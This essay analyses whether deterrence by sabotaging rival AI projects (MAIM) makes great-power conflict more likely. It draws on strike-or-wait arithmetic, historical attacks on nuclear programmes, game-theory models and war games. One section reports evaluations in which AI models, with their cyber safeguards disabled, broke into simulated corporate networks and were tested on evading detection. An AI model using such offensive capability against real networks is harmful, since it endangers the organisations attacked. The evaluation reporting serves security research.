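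With the earlier figures for the two kinds of attack, the frightened state would try a covert cyberattack once its suspicion reached 5%, but a missile strike only once it reached 30%. Good cyber defences would therefore prevent many small attacks, but the attacks that remained would be much more violent. Ten covert attacks that each have a 2% chance of leading to war have a combined chance of 18%, and a single missile strike could easily be riskier than that.

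China might have particular trouble with such a threat. Delaney notes that it does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. Chinese leaders would therefore be reluctant to fire long-range missiles at a datacentre, which makes an attack less likely but also the threat less believable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that one frightened state without capable hackers might be enough to cause a crisis, even if other states still have the cyber option. They also doubt that hacking is a very powerful weapon now, since even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen few cyberattacks with severe effects. If hackers can do only minor damage to a well-run AI project, the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are already weak, and better defences would take away less than the objection assumes.

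They don't reject deterrence on these grounds. They think an open race to AGI also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

### What AI is doing to cyber attack and defence

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made breaking into ordinary networks much easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on simulated company networks by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's test attack on a small, weakly defended network. The hardest network the institute has built since, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run without human help.

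Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack on a leading laboratory in several ways. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

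Other evaluations give a mixed picture of how the models would do against better defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded at every task in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. However, its success rate at evading detection was 52%, barely above its predecessor's 51%, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Before Astra's release, OpenAI assessed the model and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which includes attacks on hardened real-world systems.

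Weak evasion matters for sabotage because a saboteur often has to stay hidden for weeks. An operation with a 52% chance of avoiding detection at each of three stages would go unnoticed only about 14% of the time.

Breaking in also doesn't guarantee lasting damage, since the victim may restore its model from a backup. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting into a laboratory's network from 40% to 90%, but an intruder still has only a 20% chance of doing lasting damage. The chance of successful sabotage then rises from 8% to 18%. For a covert attack that costs 2, the calmer state's threshold falls from 25% to 11%. Easier hacking could make sabotage attempts much more common even if most achieved little.

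RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can use proven technology to build datacentres today that protect AI models from the most capable states. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and relies on mathematical methods to check that systems behave as intended. These defences against hacking would not stop a missile. The design is also for inference, the running of finished models. A research site would be harder to seal off because developing new models involves constant changes to code and data.

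New AI models make Delaney's suggestion of moderate security harder to carry out, because it depends on a laboratory keeping criminals out while leaving great powers a way in. If a criminal with a capable model can attack almost as well as a government agency, the laboratory may have to either keep both out or remain open to both.

For now, the balance seems to have shifted towards attackers, at least against networks with ordinary protection. That may change for the most advanced projects, because the leading laboratories get the best models first. A laboratory with a three-month lead can use a model its rival doesn't yet have to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Its engineers might not keep up, since they are also adding code that may contain new flaws. But a rival that expects them to succeed will think its best chance of sabotage is now, before it knows whether sabotage is necessary.

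## What do past strikes on weapons programmes and war games show?

Nobody has yet fought over superintelligence, but governments have often had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. Like projects to build superintelligence, those programmes took years and depended on a few large, fragile buildings, and outsiders were unsure how far they had got.

### How often do states strike first?

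In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three started by fear of an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War in 1967. He thought other motives mattered in those three as well.

Reiter's explanation is that striking first is politically damaging. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir turned down a preemptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support if Israel seemed to have started the war. She could wait because she expected Israel to survive the first attack. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might not feel able to wait.

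Reiter counted wars, not crises, so his figure does not show how often governments with a chance to strike first took it. A covert operation that led to no war would not appear in his data. Most maiming attacks would resemble preventive wars more closely than preemptive ones, and preventive wars are much more common. Together, the two kinds make up between 19% and 33% of major wars between states since Napoleon's time, depending on how scholars classify the cases.

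### Which nuclear programmes have states attacked?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In their statistical tests, such cases were more likely when the two states had already been in a violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states had opposed foreign policies.

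The estimated effect of past violence is about 2.8 times its standard error (a measure of how far an estimate might vary by chance), so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team later reran this calculation with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same number. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the pattern would hold for other weapons or periods.

Their most worrying finding for MAIM is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states from striking. In the strike-or-wait model, this would mean frightened governments give little weight to C, the harm they suffer by striking.

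But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so any retaliation would have been conventional. Fuhrmann's later survey of cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also includes several in which the expected consequences helped deter an attack. American officials held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. India left Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta alone partly because it feared condemnation. In each case a government seriously considered an attack and then decided against it, so a statistical test that groups serious consideration with actual attacks could easily miss this restraint.

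The finding about autocracies fits poorly with the usual picture of MAIM, in which China sabotages an American project. Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also built or considered building the bomb. On this record, a Chinese AI project would be the more likely target. That is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly. But democracies have not been entirely safe, since Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967 and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984.

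States carried out most of these attacks during wars that had already begun. The earliest targeted a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the Allies thought was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. A British commando raid in 1942 failed. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set production back by only a few months. The next year, saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the heavy water out of Norway. The Allies had to keep attacking even though they could focus on a single bottleneck and didn't have to worry about starting a war.

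### When the programme may not exist

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain in *Known Unknowns* (2014) how hidden programmes can lead to war. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm. A rival that can see the state arming can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. The state then gains nothing by arming, and peace holds without an attack. MAIM is meant to work the same way.

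A state that can arm in secret may hope to finish before anyone notices. If its rival never attacked on mere suspicion, the state would have every reason to try. A rival that always attacked would leave the state nothing to gain by arming, so the state would stop and the attacks would become pointless. Because neither policy can last, the state sometimes arms, its rival sometimes attacks, and some of the attacks hit countries that were not arming.

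Debs and Monteiro find that these mistaken attacks become more likely as attacks become more effective. In the strike-or-wait model, this happens because more effective sabotage lowers the level of suspicion at which a state attacks. When sabotage works half the time, the calmer state attacks once its suspicion passes 40%, so up to 60% of its attacks can hit harmless projects. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 25%, and the share of mistaken attacks can rise to 75%. Better sabotage, which the recent advances in AI hacking could bring, therefore strengthens the threat against visible AI projects but makes mistaken attacks more likely when projects are hidden.

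The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it suspected Iraq of having weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme. Its other reasons for the war make it hard to tell how much this suspicion mattered. Still, the invasion shows that a powerful state may go to war over a weapons programme on ambiguous evidence when it expects to win easily.

### Attacks that governments decided against

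In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would soon have a nuclear bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. Although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, the United States chose not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

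American officials had become somewhat less afraid of a Chinese bomb. In the model's terms, they had lowered their estimate of L, the loss they would suffer if China succeeded. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify an attack that would do serious political damage or carry high military risks. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that point.

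The attack might also have failed. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, so bombing the suspected plutonium sites could have left China's first bomb intact. Arnold similarly worries that analysts who watch datacentres could miss a new algorithm.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, when it seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union held back.

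India and Pakistan came closest to the preemptive spiral that Arnold describes. Indian leaders considered destroying the Kahuta plant with Israeli help in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan that India dropped at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking India's installations during the 1984 crisis. Each side had good reason to fear the other, but neither attacked. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

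Allies can also disagree about whether to strike the same target. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the raid would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country with no warning or public justification would bring "severe blowback". He declined, and Israel destroyed the reactor on its own. Israel borders Syria and had fought several wars against it, so it had more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the attack, so Bush may have overestimated at least some of the blowback.

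### Osirak and the secret programme that followed

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows how ordinary progress on a construction project can create use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Israeli leaders wanted to bomb the reactor before it began operating, because a later attack might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. They could have learned more about Iraq's intentions by waiting, but once the reactor was running, they would no longer have been willing to bomb it.

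The evidence about Iraq's intentions was ambiguous. France had supplied the Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had safeguards there that should have made military use difficult. But Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said after the raid that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" if Israel had stood by. The purpose of a large commercial datacentre would be just as ambiguous to a fearful government.

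The Osirak raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Scholars still dispute whether it slowed Iraq down. Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Other critics had reached similar conclusions earlier. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, cites Richard Betts's *The Osirak Fallacy* and an article by Reiter that puts the word "success" in quotation marks.

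Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor made the Iraqi effort harder to see. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear sites because American planners did not know where they were, or that they existed. Inspectors uncovered much of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war. Defenders of the raid can argue that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, though nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

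A maiming attack on a commercial AI laboratory could have a similar effect. A government that had left AI to private companies might start its own secret project, and its rivals would know less about that project than about the laboratory they had attacked.

### From Stuxnet to open war with Iran

Stuxnet, a much quieter attack, was a worm that made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Abecassis's figure of 11% is about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran replaced the damaged machines and kept enriching uranium. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

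The Stuxnet operation did not start a war, and it may have helped to postpone one. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that one US aim was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that small acts of sabotage can replace large ones. But the delay was temporary, and the discovery of the worm helped Iran defend itself against the next one.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership. Nine days later the United States attacked enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, retaliated by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

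Officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

The disagreement was partly about what to measure. Rebuilding an enrichment plant takes longer than using material that survived the bombing. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, so the attacks, like the raid on Osirak, left outsiders knowing less about what remained. An attack on an AI project would raise the same problem, because destroying a datacentre would reveal little about where the developer keeps its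 copies of the model.

Iran was also a harder target than Iraq or Syria, each of which had one critical facility when Israel attacked. Fuhrmann, writing years before the war, listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If an attack on each site had a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six would be only 53%.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and were waging another campaign against it by March 2026. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's datacentres were retaliation for the second campaign, not an attempt to stop an AI project, so they are weak evidence of when a government would strike an AI laboratory. They show that a country at war with a nuclear power may attack that power's companies abroad.

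### Did nuclear weapons protect the target?

| Target | What the threatened state did | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | No |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack and held back | Yes, with a small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India planned a raid and dropped it | Probably not at first |
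| Syria, 2007 | The United States declined to attack; Israel bombed the reactor | No |
| Iran, up to 2010 | The United States and Israel, by most accounts, sabotaged centrifuges | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | No |

In every case in the table that ended in an attack, the target had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann records one exception outside the table, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles landed nowhere near it, and Iraq was already under heavy bombardment, so it had little to lose.

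The record makes an open strike by one great power on another's AI facilities look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison between MAIM and American action against Iran is weak because Iran could not threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons cannot fully explain restraint, since the United States also held back from attacking China before China had any.

The same record is less reassuring about covert sabotage. Stuxnet modestly delayed Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war, and nuclear weapons do little to deter such attacks. Covert sabotage of AI could therefore be much more common than the historical rate of air strikes implies.

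### The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma

There is no historical case in which two nuclear powers raced for a technology that each thought could be decisive and that either could sabotage, so researchers have turned to models and games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. The model has no human players, and neither country can attack the other.

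The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the more careful country finishes first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either country speeds up, both lose c, which represents the harm from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the better chance of winning is worth 16.

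| One country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 60 | 60 |
| It speeds up alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both speed up | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival speeds up | 34 | 14 |

When c is 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, neither country gains by speeding up alone, so two careful countries can stay careful. But a country that expects its rival to speed up still does better by speeding up too, because it gets 30 instead of 14. Agreement about the danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

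Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. Let p be the chance that none does in a given round. In the simpler version, where each country keeps to one pace, restraint holds if its interim benefits exceed those of speeding up alone by more than (1 − p)/p times the net gain from speeding up. With c at 10, that net gain is 6. Restraint then has to be worth only about 0.7 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, when a threatened rival also has the least time to check whether its fears are justified.

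The threat of sabotage could change these incentives even if it never halted a project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival's sabotage will wipe out the head start of a country that speeds up. The better chance of winning is then worth 8 instead of 16, which is less than the loss of 10 from speeding up, so two careful countries could both stay careful. This is a good argument for a modest version of MAIM, but it works only if the rival can tell which projects have sped up, because a country that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to be careful.

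That is a difficult condition, and the model cannot test it because both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. The most important omissions for crisis instability are private information and differing perceptions, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things future work should add.

Root includes sabotage in his model and finds that it makes matters worse. In his basic game, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which increases the instability. His result about repeated rounds contrasts with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which patient countries can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to speed up later. Both results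 depend on the moves and payoffs that the modellers chose.

### What people do in simulated AI races

In tabletop exercises, people play governments or their advisers, and a facilitator usually decides what their moves achieve. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis describes what he has seen in two of these exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and he calls this a stable dynamic. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes could halt AI development.

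This resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's basic game. The players' sabotage didn't have the effect MAIM's proponents hope for, since nobody stopped pursuing advanced AI, but it also didn't usually grow into the preemptive spiral that Arnold fears.

Abecassis admits that his sample is limited, and he doesn't give the number of games. Even 20 independent games without a halt would be compatible with a true halt rate of up to about 14%. The rules may also have determined this result. If a facilitator assumes that a successful act of sabotage delays a project by three months, players can delay the project many times but never stop it.

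TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a less calm session of *Intelligence Rising*, a similar exercise, held in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator warned that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. A maiming attack on the supply chain, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as especially effective, could have the same side effect.

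RAND has run the largest series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI". Girven, whose team runs them, reports 52 sessions over a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios and lasting two hours. The total of more than 1,400 player hours works out to about 13 people per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In each session, someone playing the national security adviser leads the group in working out what the crisis means for the United States.

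*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the "Two Moonshots" scenario, participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive American response. The strike-or-wait model predicts this for people who expect a large L. The finding doesn't prove that the belief caused the aggression, because nobody assigned the participants their beliefs, and people who already favour a hard line on China may also be quicker to believe that the winner takes everything.

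An experiment can deal with this problem by assigning the conditions at random. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games in 2023 that did this. The level of the rival's AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. That counts against the idea that fear of a rival's AI automatically makes people aggressive. But these games were about AI as an addition to ordinary military power, and few players in 2023 would have imagined it overturning nuclear deterrence.

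Small experiments can also miss real effects. Suppose facing a more advanced rival raised the share of teams that chose to attack from 30% to 50%. Ten games with each type of rival would show, on average, three attacks against the less advanced one and five against the more advanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Games and real leaders

War games are better at revealing misunderstandings than at estimating the chance of war. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis that he helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One session cannot show how often real officials would make this mistake, but it does show that informed people can make it. This matters for Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to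 use limited sabotage as a warning, because a side that can mistake restraint for preparation can also mistake a small attack for the start of a large one.

Estimates of escalation vary with a study's design even when AI models replace the human players, so a government could be alarmed or reassured depending on which study it relied on. In a 2026 game that War on the Rocks describes, AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The two states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, although the designers had expected escalation because earlier studies with AI players had found it. The designers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.

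Human players at least share some of the habits and fears of real officials, but they know nobody will die and that the game will soon be over. A player who orders a strike near the end may never have to deal with the retaliation. This could make players more reckless than leaders. They could also be calmer, because they have no voters, generals or intelligence chiefs pressing them to act, and they have not spent months afraid of losing their country.

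The other large difference is time. Players in a two-hour session have minutes to make the kind of decision that American officials debated for years before China's first nuclear test. Before they had to decide, those officials found reasons to think they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Short exercises leave little time to reconsider in this way, and they may overstate how quickly governments would act, unless AI progress becomes so fast that real leaders have no more time than the players do.

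## Is the instability built in, or can it be managed?

Governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme usually decided case by case and often held back. MAIM would make readiness to sabotage a permanent policy. In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that such a policy could be highly unstable. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they say it will be so hard to know when a rival's AI has become dangerous that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". This is why they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

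Much of that danger comes from poor evidence, which would trouble rivals under any policy. A standing threat makes the danger worse, because a government that has promised to act looks weak if it ignores a doubtful warning. Suppose a state counts that loss of credibility as 5 units in the strike-or-wait model, where attacking does it 20 units of harm. The calmer state, which expects to lose 100 units from a rival's dominance, then attacks once its suspicion passes 30% instead of 40%. For the frightened state, which expects to lose 400, the threshold falls from 10% to 7.5%.

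### Would states have to carry out the threat?

A hair trigger would matter less if the threat of sabotage worked so well that no state tested it. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would work that well, because a state loses its AI programme whether it backs down or is sabotaged.

Suppose finishing the project would be worth V to the state, and sabotage would stop it with probability q. Giving up is worth nothing, while carrying on is worth V(1 − q) on average, so the state does better to carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. To deter the state, a successful attack must also inflict extra harm greater than V(1 − q)/q. If V is 100, that harm must exceed about 11 when sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, and 100 when it succeeds half the time.

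If the threat fails, the threatening state has to attack or back down, so a policy meant to make attacks unnecessary could cause them.

The objection is strongest against a demand to stop all AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten only the riskiest methods, so a state that avoided them could keep a profitable AI industry. Suppose that industry is worth 30, a successful race is worth 100, and a maiming attack would leave the state with neither. If such attacks succeed nine times in ten, racing is worth only 10 on average, so restraint is better. If they succeed half the time, racing is worth 50 and the threat doesn't deter it.

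This answer only works if the attack would destroy the ordinary industry too. An attack that removed one research project and left everything else running would be much less likely to start a war. But the more narrowly a state limits its sabotage, the less it deters, because a racer that would keep its 30 units loses nothing by trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful against a state that races anyway, partly because a state that kept going despite escalating sabotage would reveal its intentions. But by the time a state has ignored several attacks and hardened its datacentres, its rivals may know its intentions yet have little chance of stopping it.

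### Does the danger come from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Spies already have reason to watch foreign AI projects, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, even when little is at stake. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, states will sabotage each other anyway, and MAIM would give the sabotage some rules.

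They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They think those words fit a bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is self-defence. That is reasonable if there is a bid, but a government that sabotages what turns out to be a commercial product has not defended itself.

The reply is right about where the fear comes from, but MAIM could still make the consequences better or worse than in an unmanaged race. Suppose an unmanaged race produces ten suspicious projects, rivals sabotage 30% of them, and 20% of those attacks grow into serious crises. The expected number of crises is 0.6. Now suppose that under MAIM, deterrence cuts the number of suspicious projects to six, greater acceptance of sabotage raises the share attacked to 50%, and agreed procedures cut the share of attacks that escalate to 10%. The expected number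 falls to 0.3. But if there are nine suspicious projects, half are attacked, and 15% of attacks escalate, it rises to almost 0.7. Hendrycks and Khoja's case therefore depends on deterrence and agreed procedures preventing more crises than the extra sabotage causes.

An unmanaged race is also a low standard of comparison, because Barnett and Scher think it too carries a high risk of war. If both sides promised not to attack, there might be fewer strikes, but the promises would not slow the race. That arrangement could be preferable to MAIM for people who mainly fear war, but not for those who mainly fear losing control of AI.

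A negotiated limit would address both fears, if governments could agree on one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. If so, the agreement would still need a threat behind it, but governments would act on that threat when a country broke a published rule, and other countries could help judge whether it had done so. That would be safer than one government acting alone on a private suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to such agreements, so the dispute is partly about whether threats would help governments agree on a limit or make them too suspicious to negotiate.

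In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest test for all these arrangements. They argue that people can build a world in which they keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if competing powers stay stable enough to allow it. By that standard, a temporary arrangement could be useful if it lasted while people built that world.

### Predicting MAIM and recommending it

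In his IAPS review, Oscar Delaney separates two claims about MAIM that people often confuse. The first is a prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation to help bring this about, on the grounds that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

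Delaney's prediction has three steps: China expects near-total disempowerment (70%), it then delays American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome implied by Delaney's estimates | Chance |
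|---|---|
| China does not expect near-total disempowerment | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row matters most for crisis instability. It includes the escalation that MAIM's critics fear, but it doesn't necessarily mean war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on. By these estimates, four in ten successful sabotage campaigns would have this outcome.

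Delaney notes that the steps affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States might not race openly if it expected to back down after an attack. He thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. An American government could also avoid seeming to surrender by saying it had slowed down for its own safety reasons. That would be much harder to say if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, so Chinese sabotage would be less dangerous if China also held back its own projects.

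A reader who commented on the review put the chance of a milder outcome, persistent hacking without missile strikes, at about 60%. The reader thinks sabotage could give an angry American government an outlet, because hacking Chinese projects in return would be easier and safer than widening the conflict. But the reader expects this low-level contest to last only a few years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it.

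Whether to recommend MAIM also depends on what people value, so two people who agree about all its dangers could still disagree about supporting it. Delaney compares a world in which MAIM leads to nuclear war, one in which it produces a joint slowdown, and one in which the United States races without being attacked. Suppose the chance of keeping superintelligence under control is 50% if the United States races and 80% after a joint slowdown. Suppose also that success is worth 100, and that nuclear war and loss of control are both worth 0. MAIM is then better than racing if its risk of nuclear war is below 37.5%. For someone who values success after a slowdown at only 70, because that future would be shared with China, the limit is about 11%.

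### What officials and their advisers have said

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on AGI and American competition with China. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) ("US Think Tank Lists Bombing Chinese AI Data Centres as an Option"), the report recommends rehearsing how and when the United States might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI first. At an event soon afterwards, Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese datacentres, and acknowledged that such action could lead to all-out war.

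Deciding in advance what evidence would justify an attack could make a government more careful, because officials would have to meet a standard they set while calm. But a rival that hears about the planning may conclude that an attack is more likely. Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reacted this way in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) ("If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, Hit Back at Its Homeland"). He argues that China should treat an American strike on its datacentres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and datacentres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American mainland with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles.

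Hu says he wants to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. But American sensors cannot detect whether an incoming warhead is nuclear, so the retaliation he describes could pressure an American president to launch on warning.

Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and Hu writes that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. Officials did speak publicly in the same period about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which could include the power supplies that datacentres need. On 26 August the US Justice Department and FBI announced the seizure of internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. They said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the platforms against American critical infrastructure.

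The next day Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, rejected the accusation. Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear* that Lin accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and planting the means to disrupt it later. Lin described this as preparation for possible large-scale destruction. Legal Daily (2026) adds that Lin urged both countries to uphold international rules in cyberspace and settle such problems through dialogue between equals.

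Lin's statement, though not about AI laboratories, suggests how China might react to finding American hackers inside one. Hendrycks and Khoja regard preparing such attacks as routine work for a cyber command, whereas Lin treats the preparation as a serious threat. Under MAIM, both countries would need hidden access to each other's projects, and each discovery of that access could start a quarrel even before any sabotage.

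### An escalation ladder and a way to talk

A shared escalation ladder is meant to prevent that kind of misunderstanding. If both governments know that a spoiled training run is a warning, the victim has less reason to think a war has begun, and the attacker can expect a milder response. In the strike-or-wait model, this lowers C, the harm a state expects to suffer if it attacks.

The two sides would first have to agree on which attacks are worse than others. Delaney's escalation ladder, for example, places repeated assassinations of leading researchers below conventional missile strikes, but a government might well think the murder of its scientists was worse than a missile that hit an empty building. The ladder would make a crisis worse if the victim saw an attack as a much larger step than the attacker intended.

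A ladder that both sides accept could also make sabotage too easy. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. When rivals feel sure that a conflict won't become a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels. Suppose agreed rules cut the chance that each covert attack causes a serious crisis from 4% to 2%, but states then make 15 attacks instead of five. The chance of at least one serious crisis rises from 18% to 26%.

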